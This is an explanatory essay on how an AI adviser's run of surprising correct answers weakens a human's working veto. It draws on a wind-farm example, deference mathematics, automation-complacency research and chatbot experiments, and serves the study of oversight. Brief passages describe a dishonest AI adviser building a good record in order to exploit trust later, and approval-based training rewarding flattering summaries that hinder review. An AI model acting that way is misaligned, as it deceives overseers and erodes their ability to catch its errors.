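# How an AI's Record of Surprising Correct Answers Weakens the Human Veto

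## The human veto and how a record of correct answers weakens it

A human veto over an AI system is a person's power to reject the system's recommendations before anyone acts on them. Hospitals, lenders and courts that use AI recommendations often leave the final decision to a doctor, a loan officer or a judge, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines the "human-in-the-loop" as a decision-maker who keeps the discretion to override an AI's recommendations. An AI adviser that is often right can weaken the veto even if no one takes it away, especially when the AI is right in cases where the person was sure it was wrong.

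In a hypothetical case, an engineer approves maintenance orders for a large wind farm. An AI system processes each turbine's sensor data and recommends either stopping the turbine for repair or leaving it running, and nothing happens until she signs. In March the system recommends stopping a turbine whose readings look normal to her. She rejects the order and writes a page explaining why. Her manager sends a crew up anyway, and they find a crack in a gearbox bearing. In May the system recommends leaving a turbine running when she would stop it. She notes her doubts in the file but signs, and the turbine runs all summer without trouble. By autumn she still has occasional doubts but no longer writes them down. A year on, she reads the summary of each recommendation, finds it sensible and signs. She could not say what she would have recommended herself, because she has stopped working it out.

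### Formal and working vetoes

A veto is formal if it exists on paper, and working if the person would use it when the advice is bad. In the second year, the engineer's formal veto is as strong as it was in the first, but she has probably lost her working veto. A log full of approvals does not show whether a working veto is gone, because someone who signs five hundred sound recommendations in a row may still have one and no occasion to use it.

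The distinction is older than modern AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated the right to decide from effective control over decisions. In their economic model a boss can always reverse a subordinate, but a boss who knows little about the options does best to approve what a well-informed subordinate proposes, provided their aims do not clash too badly. The boss chooses how hard to study the options. With probability E the study succeeds, and she picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. Otherwise she depends on the subordinate, who is informed with probability e and proposes his own favourite. That project is worth αB to her on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff is

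EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of studying.

Each unit increase in E is therefore worth B(1 − eα) to the boss, before subtracting the effort it takes. If the subordinate is informed half the time and α is 0.8, that comes to 0.6B. If e and α are both 0.95, it is about 0.1B. The higher e and α are, the less the boss gains by looking, and a boss who has not looked approves whatever the subordinate proposes. Aghion and Tirole take α as given, but the engineer has to estimate both e and α from experience. Each time the system turns out to be right when she disagreed with it, she has a reason to raise her estimate of e. She may also raise her estimate of α, with less justification.

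Several recent papers apply this idea to AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that managers can keep formal sign-off while real authority passes to a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that users who repeatedly see a system perform well may begin to defer to it, which creates an informal hierarchy. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) does not count a person as an overseer if they must click "approve" on every decision but exercise no judgement.

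To stop a bad recommendation, the engineer has to form her own view, notice that it conflicts with the system's, voice her objection and refuse to sign. If any of these steps fails, so does the veto. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a similar loop, in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. It also lists what each part needs.

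People need information and effort to form their own view, and they can do so more easily before they see the AI's answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before reaching their own. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

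The engineer can notice the conflict only if her own view is definite enough. If she has only a vague sense that a turbine has been running rough, a fluent summary recommending that it stay in service can dispel her doubt before she recognises it as one. Even a definite view helps little when the crucial reading is late, in another system or easy to misread. Gaube and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the right information is available, whether overseers detect it and whether they interpret it correctly.

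Objecting also takes willingness, which the same framework lists alongside authority and skill. Willingness varies with a person's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility, and intervening can also cost money or damage a reputation. An engineer whose last three objections failed in front of her colleagues still has the authority to object, but she may no longer be willing to use it.

A reviewer who sees a problem then has to act on it, and she may still lack the time or the standing to stop anything, even if she reports it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight", in which the organisation keeps the appearance of control while its actual control weakens.

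In the invented case, the engineer lost the steps of the veto in reverse order, starting with the refusal. In May she still formed a view, noticed the conflict and wrote it down, but she signed anyway. By autumn she had stopped writing the conflict down, and a year later she had stopped forming a view. These stages look alike from outside because each ends in a signature, but the same remedy would not work for all of them. A rule protecting staff who refuse to sign might have helped her in May, but not a year later, when she no longer had any objections.

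### Why surprising answers matter more than easy ones

Suppose the system correctly recommends stopping a turbine that is visibly shedding parts. Any engineer would have recommended the same. The engineer with the veto learns that the system gets obvious cases right, but her own judgement would have been just as accurate here.

The AI's answer about the bearing in March was different because it was counterintuitive, and a competent person would have rejected it before learning that it was right. The engineer learned from it that the sensor data held a pattern she could not read, and that her confidence had been misplaced. The second lesson weakens her veto, because she has to rely on her confidence when she refuses to sign. An engineer who remembers being certain and wrong will be somewhat suspicious the next time she feels certain.

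For the same reason the adviser's overall accuracy is a poor guide to what happens next. A system can be right 95% of the time mostly on orders that the engineer would have written herself. What bears on her next objection is the disagreement record, the share of past disagreements in which the adviser turned out to be right. If the two have disagreed ten times and the system was right in nine, she has ten cases' worth of direct evidence about her objections, however many thousand routine orders lie in between. (How far such a record fixes the probability that her next objection is right is a further matter, since the next case may differ from the last ten.)

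None of this happens without feedback, which means learning afterwards, from a source other than the adviser, which answer was correct. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes two ways people might judge an adviser without feedback. If they only count how often the adviser agrees with them, they can never discover that the adviser is more accurate than they are. They can instead give more weight to agreement on the answers they felt sure of. Those answers are the most likely to be right, so a good adviser will tend to share them, and people who judge advisers this way can come to recognise one who is better than they are.

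But under either method, a recommendation that contradicts a confident view counts against the adviser. If the crew had not climbed the tower in March, the engineer would have taken the order as a sign that the system was unreliable. The crew's report made the same disagreement evidence for the system and against her.

### How researchers measure giving way

Giving way means dropping one's own objection and following the adviser. Psychologists study this with the judge-adviser experiment, in which a participant (the "judge") answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then answers again. The second answer is final, so the judge can reject the advice, as a person with a veto can.

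In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out that without the judge's first answer, nobody can tell whether a judge who ends up agreeing with the adviser changed her mind or would have given the same answer alone. They also exclude cases in which the first answer already matches the advice, because an unchanged answer there doesn't show whether the judge relied on the adviser or on herself.

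Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no independent first answer, because the case and the recommendation arrive together, as they do for the engineer. An experiment with this design makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, so it guarantees that they form a view, which the engineer eventually stopped doing. It can show how readily people abandon an objection, but it is poorly suited to showing whether they stop forming objections.

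Researchers follow the process over time by repeating the cycle and adding feedback. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had participants forecast river levels over ten rounds. In each round, participants made a forecast, saw another labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human expert, revised their own, and then learned the true level. The two labels let the researchers look for algorithm aversion (giving an algorithm's advice less weight than the same advice from a person) and its opposite, algorithm appreciation.

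Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied advice given in conversation rather than as a bare forecast. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, rated their confidence in each answer and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. The first four conversations established the adviser's record, and the fifth measured how that record affected participants. In the first experiment, the adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the researchers showed participants the correct answer after every round. In another experiment, they withheld it. The researchers chose early questions that participants had answered with high confidence, so that a correction would contradict an answer they felt sure of.

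When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a judge first estimates 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 150. She has moved 50 of the 100 units between her estimate and the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. The formula measures only the size of the movement, so a judge who dropped to 50 after the same advice would also score 0.5, and researchers have to check for such cases.

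When the answers are choices, researchers use the switch rate, which *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines as the fraction of disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. The rate is far more informative when calculated separately for right and wrong advice. Switching to right advice corrects a mistake, while rejecting it is under-reliance. Switching to wrong advice is over-reliance, while rejecting it is a correct use of the veto.

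These are measures of reliance, which is acting on advice. Trust is an attitude towards the adviser, and a person can have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues describe a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the recommendation after concluding that it is the best option available. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. The engineer might therefore sign an order out of admiration for the system or because many other orders are waiting.

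### Why a falling veto rate is ambiguous

If the engineer vetoes fewer recommendations each month, she may be learning when the system is right or giving up her own judgment, and the veto rate alone cannot show which. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) criticize the switch rate and the simple rate of agreement with the AI because neither shows whether the person followed the right advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows it two-thirds of the time. The final decisions can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100% accurate, depending on which recommendations the person rejects.

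The same thing can happen over time at the wind farm. Suppose the system issues 100 recommendations a month and 90 of them are right. Each recommendation is either to stop a turbine or to leave it running, so vetoing a wrong one produces the correct decision. In the first month, the engineer vetoes 20. The other rows of the table show different outcomes she might have reached a year later.

| | Vetoes | Bad recommendations stopped (of 10) | Good recommendations blocked (of 90) | Correct final decisions (of 100) |
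|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 20 | 8 | 12 | 86 |
| Later, better at telling good from bad | 8 | 8 | 0 | 98 |
| Later, more reluctant to object | 8 | 5 | 3 | 92 |
| Later, vetoing almost at random | 8 | 1 | 7 | 84 |
| Later, signing everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Three of the later rows have the same veto rate, though they describe an expert, a diffident engineer and someone making only a token effort. A single rate combines a person's general willingness to take advice with her ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. A good record can make her more willing to take an AI's advice without changing her ability to tell when it is wrong.

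In the last row, an engineer who has given up entirely makes more correct decisions than she did when she was trying, because in the first month she blocked more good recommendations than bad ones. A manager watching accuracy would see improvement even though all ten bad recommendations went through. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore warn against judging by accuracy alone, as well as by reliance alone. Assessing the veto requires knowing how many of the bad recommendations the person still stops, and that takes feedback on individual cases.

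Even with such figures, people disagree about how to interpret the engineer's story. Some think she learned correctly by giving way, because she had good evidence that the system judged turbines better than she did, and it would have been stubborn to keep objecting as before. Others think the wind farm has lost its oversight and kept only her signature, since, as Mitchell and colleagues put it, "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". Still others consider her an exception and think the more common and more harmful mistake is still that people reject good advice because it contradicts them.

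## The case for deferring to an adviser with the better record

People who defend the engineer's decision to defer treat her objection as evidence about the turbine, to be given only as much weight as the record of similar objections supports. If those objections have usually been wrong, a new one is a poor reason to think the system has made a mistake, however strongly she feels it. An engineer who keeps vetoing an adviser with a better record than her own will, on average, make worse decisions than one who accepts its advice.

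### The odds in a disagreement

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether to stop a turbine or leave it running. The adviser answers correctly with probability a and the person with probability h. Assume that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right. The adviser is right and the person wrong with probability a(1 − h), and the reverse happens with probability h(1 − a). Given a disagreement, the probability that the adviser is right is therefore

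a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

This is above one half whenever a is greater than h. (If there are more than two possible answers, both parties can be wrong and still disagree, so the formula needs an extra term.)

Suppose the system judges 95% of turbines correctly and the engineer judges 70% correctly. Out of 1,000 turbines, both are right on 665 and both are wrong on 15. They disagree on the other 320, and the system is right on 285 of those, or 89%. If she signs every recommendation, she gets 950 decisions right. If she vetoes every recommendation she disagrees with, she gets 700 right, the same as if she had no adviser. If she vetoes half of those, without being able to tell which are wrong, she gets 825 right.

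A person who is right 70% of the time may find it odd that her objections are right only 11% of the time. This happens because her mistakes are concentrated in the cases where she and the system disagree. In 1,000 cases, she makes 300 mistakes, 285 of them in disagreements. The system makes only 50 mistakes, 35 of them in disagreements, so she is right in 35 of the 320 disagreements.

If the engineer is right 99% of the time and the system is still right 95% of the time, the formula gives a 0.16 probability that the system is right when they disagree. She should then usually trust her objection, even though the system is very good.

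The relevant value of h is seldom a person's average over all cases. An engineer who is right about 70% of turbines overall may be right about 99% of those she has personally seen leaking oil. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, states the general rule. When you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself beforehand of being right in that kind of disagreement. "Beforehand" here means setting aside your detailed reasoning on the disputed question. The kind of disagreement can include how tired each of you is and how absurd you find the other's answer.

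Elga illustrates this with an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which two friends work out how to divide the bill for a modest dinner. One gets $28 and the other $280. Even if they are equally good at arithmetic, the one who got $28 should stick to it, because an answer that strikes a competent person as insane is usually wrong. Elga then supposes that the friend who got $280 finds $28 just as insane, and that in past disputes like this each has been wrong about half the time. In that case, neither should favour their own answer.

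So a confident objection should prevail if judgements made with that much confidence, in that kind of case, have a good record. Feeling certain is not enough by itself. In March the engineer was certain that the turbine was sound. Whether she was right 99% or 70% of the time when she felt that certain was a question of fact, and she had probably never had to answer it before.

### What a surprise adds

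Suppose she thinks that when she feels certain, she is right either 99% of the time or only 70% of the time. An error is 30 times as likely if the lower figure is true, since she would be wrong 30% of the time rather than 1%. A correct judgement is only about 1.4 times as likely if the higher figure is true, so it takes about ten correct judgements to offset one error. If she began 95% sure of the higher figure, the crack in the bearing should have lowered her confidence in it to about 39%, and a second error of the same kind would lower it to 2%.

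With a disagreement record, she can skip estimating a and h and simply count the system's wins. The usual starting point is the rule of succession, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If the adviser has won w of n disagreements, the estimated chance that it wins the next is

(w + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

The rule follows from treating every winning rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start and then updating on the results. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record, so 10 wins out of 10 give an estimate of 11/12, or about 0.92.

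Someone with long experience has no reason to start from such ignorance. An engineer with a good twenty-year record might begin as though she had already won eight of ten disagreements with the system. If she then lost ten in a row, the system's estimated chance of being right the next time they disagreed would rise only to 12/20, or 0.6. She can reasonably keep objecting for longer than a novice, but after a hundred straight losses even her estimate would be about 0.93.

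Only confirmed results should count toward a track record. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and compare their verdicts without learning which horses won. At first they have no reason to think either is the better judge. If one of them assumed she was 70% likely to be right in every disagreement, she would end up extremely confident that she was the better judge, only because they had disagreed a lot. Elga calls this absurd. An engineer makes the same error if she counts her unchecked vetoes as mistakes by the system.

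### When the stakes justify a veto

An objection that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. If the adviser is right with probability p, signing carries an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of following bad advice. Vetoing carries an expected cost of p times the cost of blocking good advice. The veto is therefore worth using when

cost of following bad advice ÷ cost of blocking good advice > p ÷ (1 − p).

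After 10 wins out of 10, p is 11/12 and the threshold is 11. After 100 out of 100, p is 101/102 and the threshold is 101.

Suppose that sending a crew to inspect a turbine costs €5,000 and a wrecked gearbox costs €300,000. If the system recommends leaving a turbine running and the engineer would stop it, she risks a gearbox by signing and an unnecessary inspection by vetoing. Even if she has lost her last ten disagreements with the system and has only one chance in twelve of being right, she should veto, because the odds against her are 11 to 1 and the gearbox costs 60 times as much as the inspection. After a hundred straight losses, the odds against her exceed 60 to 1 and she should sign. If the system recommends stopping the turbine, a veto risks the gearbox, so she should veto only if she is more than 98% sure.

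By this reckoning the engineer made two mistakes. In March she vetoed an order to stop a turbine, which made sense only if she had good reason to be nearly certain. In May she went against her own judgement and signed an order to leave one running, when she should have vetoed it. The system had been right in the only disagreement so far, so the rule of succession put its chance of being right in the next at 2/3. At those odds, the veto was worth using if following bad advice would cost more than twice as much as blocking good advice, and here it would have cost 60 times as much. The turbine ran all summer without trouble, but she could not have counted on that when she signed.

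The rule of succession gives an average over many possible winning rates, and a short record leaves a wide range of them open. If the adviser's true error rate in such disagreements were e, it would win n in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any higher error rate would have produced an unbroken run of wins less than one time in twenty.

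| Disagreements, all won by the adviser | Estimated chance that it wins the next | Veto if following bad advice costs more than this many times as much as blocking good advice | 95% upper bound on its error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 2 | 95% |
| 10 | 92% | 11 | 26% |
| 30 | 97% | 31 | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 101 | 3% |

An adviser that has won ten disagreements in a row could still be wrong in a quarter of such disagreements, though ten losses feel like a lot to the person who lost them. Someone who relied on the upper bound for the adviser's error rate would still veto after ten defeats if bad advice did at least about 3 times as much harm as blocking good advice, and after a hundred if it did at least about 33 times as much. At the wind farm, she would keep vetoing orders to leave a turbine running until the system had won about 180 disagreements in a row. Over many decisions, the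 estimated chance of error is the better guide for keeping average harm low, if the starting assumption is sound. The upper bound suits a person who doubts that assumption or cannot risk even one disaster.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what deference requires. A person who accepts that an adviser is usually right could still weigh its answer against her own reasons each time, or she could set those reasons aside.

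The pre-emption view, which Joseph Raz developed for political authority and Linda Zagzebski extended to belief, holds that a person should let an authority's judgement replace her own reasons on the matter. As Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), she still has those reasons and is aware of them, but she no longer counts them. Zagzebski compares such a person to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being in a hurry.

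Raz's argument for this resembles the calculation with 1,000 turbines. Suppose a person makes up her own mind first and then, whenever the authority disagrees, gives its view some extra weight. When the extra weight changes her decision, she makes mistakes only as often as the authority does. When it doesn't, she makes them as often as before, which is more often than the authority does. She can match its record only by deferring every time.

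Lackey reports that Zagzebski also draws on experiments in which subjects predict whether a green or a red light will flash next. If green flashes 75% of the time, people tend to predict green about 75% of the time, which makes them right in 62.5% of cases. Rats predict green every time and are right in 75% of cases. A person who sometimes vetoes a better adviser, with no way to tell when the adviser is wrong, loses accuracy in the same way as the people who sometimes predict red.

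Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, argues for the same view without counting results. An expert has normally considered whatever evidence a layperson has, and has judged it better. A layperson who adds that evidence to the expert's conclusion either counts it twice or gives weight to something the expert had good reason to discount. Grundmann compares this to learning that a red lamp is shining on some objects. Their red appearance is then no longer evidence of their colour, and staring at them longer does not change that. Likewise, finding her own reasons compelling does not restore their force for the layperson.

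Grundmann attaches three conditions. The person must have no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. The last condition excludes judgement calls.

Grundmann is mainly concerned with expert claims that strike a layperson as obviously false, such as the solution to the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door to show that the car is not there, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but in a number of studies about 85% of people stayed with their first choice because the odds seemed even to them. Grundmann argues that the feeling of obvious falsehood is an especially poor guide when an expert is speaking,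 because expert findings so often conflict with what laypeople already believe. If that is right, the engineer's instinct is least reliable for the counterintuitive answers she most wants to veto.

Lackey's main objection is that pre-emption leaves a person with no grounds for rejecting an outrageous claim made by an authority. In one of Lackey's examples, a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and the pastor tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces all her own reasons on the subject, she has to believe the claim.

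Grundmann replies that an expert's judgement replaces only the layperson's reasons from that expert's field. The layperson can still reject a claim because most other experts disagree with it, because it contradicts itself, or because it conflicts with what she knows from another field. Basic physics, for example, is enough to reject a forecast of raining potatoes. Grundmann concedes that a patient in an isolated community, with no idea what other doctors prescribe, could rationally believe a doctor who told him to take 4,000 pills an hour. But Grundmann adds that the patient might still need more evidence before acting on the advice, since his life is at stake. Likewise, the engineer with the veto can accept that the system is probably right and still refuse to sign, because a gearbox costs 60 times as much as an inspection.

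Pre-emption also has an awkward result when the person and the authority already agree, a problem that *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) discusses. An engineer who has worked out why a bearing is failing would have to stop relying on her own reasoning and believe her conclusion only because the system reached it too. Grundmann's book-length defence of pre-emption, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026), answers ten common objections.

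The rival position is the total-evidence view, on which an authority's judgement is a weighty reason that a person adds to her own. Lange (2025) applies this view to AI advisers in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, but still holds that the user should defer by default. The user should not defer by default if the question falls outside the field where the system has proved reliable, if there are signs of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or if the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

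Lange argues that the usual objections to pre-emption are stronger when the authority is an AI. Users who have seen a system succeed repeatedly may assume that it has already considered whatever they know, and many systems give no reasoning that would let them check. A user who has to watch for Lange's four conditions also stays involved and keeps up her skills. This gives human oversight a justification based on accuracy as well as the moral ones.

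Raz's argument already contains the main objection to weighing, which is that it helps only if the engineer can tell her good objections from her bad ones. Sometimes she can. Suppose that in 20 of her 320 disagreements with the system she has seen the oil herself, and that she is right in 18 of them. If she vetoes in those 20 and signs everything else, she gets 966 decisions right out of 1,000, which beats both her own 700 and the system's 950. Raz's argument excludes this possibility by assuming that her error rate is the same wherever she resists, but the cases in which her own reasons outweigh the authority's may well be the ones she judges best. A defender of pre-emption can answer that the system is not the better judge of turbines she has seen leaking, and so has no authority over her there. Even on that view, she has to know where her own judgement is better.

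She may also be unsure whether the adviser is the better judge. Suppose the system puts the chance that a turbine is sound at 95%, she puts it at 30%, and she is 90% sure that the system is the better judge of such cases. A simple way to combine the two estimates is to give the system's a weight of 0.9 and hers a weight of 0.1, which gives 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 0.89. Her own view still lowers the result, though only by 6.5 percentage points. She would defer completely only if she were certain that the system was the better judge, and Elga argues that people should never be quite certain of their ability to identify good advisers.

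The two views differ less about the veto than the dispute suggests. In March the engineer had the same readings as the system, no other expert on her side, and only a strong conviction to go on, so on either view she should have signed. If she had known that a technician had fitted a faulty sensor the day before, she could have used that fact on either view. In such cases, Elga advises believing what the adviser would believe if it had your information. A weather forecaster who does not know that you have been seeding the clouds will give too low a chance of rain, and you should adjust the forecast as the forecaster would if told about the seeding. With an AI adviser, the engineer can often enter the missing fact and ask again, as Lange recommends.

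The views differ more over what she should do on an ordinary day. Under pre-emption, once she has recognised the system as the better judge, she needs to form an opinion about a turbine only to check whether the conditions for deferring still hold. Lange wants her to keep forming one. The total-evidence view is more convincing, because a record of wins never makes the system's superiority certain and because some of her objections are better than others. But it does not justify frequent vetoes. If the system is right in 89% of disagreements and she has no special reason to trust this objection, weighing the evidence properly will usually lead her to sign.

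Some philosophers doubt that an AI can be an authority in the way a human expert is. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the idea against a critique by Boisseau, arguing that an AI could be a source of authority and trust whether or not it counts as an expert, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. The disagreement formula holds either way, since it would also apply to a reliable pressure gauge.

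### What the calculation assumes

The assumption that the two parties' errors are independent affects the numbers more than the conclusion. Suppose the engineer learned her trade from the same manuals that went into the system's training data, and she misses every fault that it misses. She then shares all 50 of its mistakes, and the system is right about all 250 turbines on which they disagree. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree about 350 turbines and the system is right about 300, or 86%. The system is more likely to be right in a disagreement in both cases, but her veto is useful only in the second. There she objects to all 50 of the system's bad recommendations, though it is hard to tell those objections from the 300 in which she is wrong.

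The rule of succession also requires the disagreements to be independent of one another. If all ten concerned the same bearing in the same model of turbine, the system may have learned one pattern that she doesn't know. Ten wins are then only slightly stronger evidence than one, and the threshold for a veto is closer to 2 than to 11.

The next disagreement must also be of the same kind as those in the record. A new turbine model or a software update can make it different, and a record on checkable questions may be a poor guide to judgement calls. The engineer's own behaviour can also change the kind of disagreement that arises. As she learns to give way when she is only mildly doubtful, she will raise only the objections with the strongest grounds, and her early defeats will make these look weaker than they are.

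Finally, the adviser's aims must stay the same. If the wind farm's owner retunes the system to cut this year's repair bill, it may start to recommend leaving damaged turbines running, and its record will still look good until the first gearbox fails. A dishonest adviser could even build a good record in order to exploit it later. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* is named for a related danger.

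## The case that the veto is being lost

The calculation in favour of deferring holds the engineer's accuracy fixed at 70%, its level when the system arrives. Critics of automation reject that assumption, because she was good at judging turbines from doing it every day, and a reliable system takes that daily work away from her. Suppose that after a few years of signing she judges only 60% correctly. By the same formula, the chance that the system is right when they disagree rises from 89% to 93%, so the argument for signing gets stronger as her judgement gets worse.

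On this view, the veto is weakest when the wind farm most needs it. A reliable system seldom makes a serious mistake, so when it does, the engineer is out of practice, probably isn't paying attention, and may have no opinion of her own to weigh against the recommendation.

### Ironies of automation

The argument began with industrial plants, where automatic systems took over routine control and left people to watch. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The operator must still check that the automatic system works and, when it doesn't, take over or call someone more experienced. Operators need skill at the controls to take over and an understanding of the process to find the fault. They used to maintain both by running the plant.

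An experienced operator can change the level of a process in a few actions, and the output moves quickly and smoothly to its new value. With an inexperienced operator, the output swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a year watching screens may handle the plant like a beginner. The operator also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. Bainbridge thought that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their supervisors had learned as manual operators, and that later generations would lack those skills because they would never have run a plant by hand.

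Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens.

The irony most relevant to the veto is that a person cannot check a computer's decision by redoing the work if the computer can weigh more factors, and faster, than she can. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, her sense of what is acceptable is a poor test. Bainbridge called such checking an impossible task. The engineer faced it in March, when a correct order looked plainly wrong to her.

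Forty-three years later, Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running software, with little human direction. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer". To follow an agent, a person has to keep track of its plan, the tools it picks, the files it changes and its explanations of all this. The information arrives faster than anyone can read it, so people fall back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Beginners who learn a trade while an agent does the work may never acquire the skills that Bainbridge's operators lost.

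Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired overseers approve whatever reads well, training can reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review even harder. So far, they have only inferred this risk from other findings, such as users' preference for systems that flatter them.

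One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives users a document to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This explains why adapting might be hard, but showing that people are failing to adapt requires evidence, and some of the paper's evidence is only loosely related to that question, such as brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot.

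### The complacency experiments

Psychologists tested the claim about attention long before AI agents existed. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Participants did other tasks in a flight simulation while an automatic system handled the monitoring, and they had to notice when it failed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse at detecting failures.

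When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So a steady record made people worse at detecting failures only when they had something else to do. We would also expect this if people were dividing their attention sensibly, since checking a steady system takes time from their other tasks. An engineer who only reviewed turbine orders might stay alert for longer than one who also schedules the crews and answers the phone.

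Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people monitored a system less well as it became more reliable. Critics of automation fear this pattern, but it does not necessarily let more errors through. Suppose a wind farm's system makes 100 bad recommendations in 1,000 and an alert overseer stops 80 of them, so 20 get through. A better system makes only 10 bad recommendations in 1,000, but its overseer has stopped looking and catches none. Uncaught errors have fallen by half, even though the wind farm has lost its working veto.

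To show that the loss does harm, critics must also show that the remaining errors are worse than the old ones, or that many occur at once. Both are possible. If one faulty update reached every turbine, the system could issue hundreds of bad orders in an afternoon, and the engineer would be the only check unaffected by the fault. The average number of errors in an ordinary year is a poor guide to how well she would do that day.

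### Giving way to an AI that is wrong

Recent experiments with chatbots suggest that people can start deferring to an AI quickly, without years of lost practice. Shaw and Nave (2026), who call this "cognitive surrender", secretly controlled whether an AI assistant gave right or wrong answers. Participants who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure removed the effect.

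Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit that they don't know, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who all answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would be likely to make something up, and the model they used was almost always wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question, and only some of them had access to the AI's answers.

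| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| 2: the same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b | 32% | 2% |
| 3: with money at stake and reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
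| 4: the same, with money at stake and reminders | 39% | 7% |

When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Without the penalty, guessing could only help them. In experiment 4, the paid participants without AI answered 27% of questions correctly and 34% wrongly. Those who saw the AI's answers got 14% right and 79% wrong. Over six questions, that comes to an average loss of about 4 cents without AI and 39 cents with it.

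People with access to the AI were also more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 in the second experiment when no money was at stake, compared with 30 for people on their own.

Marcoccia and colleagues point out that the AI must have done more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Without money at stake, participants who had the AI answered more questions than the others but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have reached. Nobody recorded participants' first answers, so we cannot tell who changed their minds. In experiment 3, payment reduced requests for AI advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised correct answers from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the AI affects people's willingness to use their judgement more than their ability to do so.

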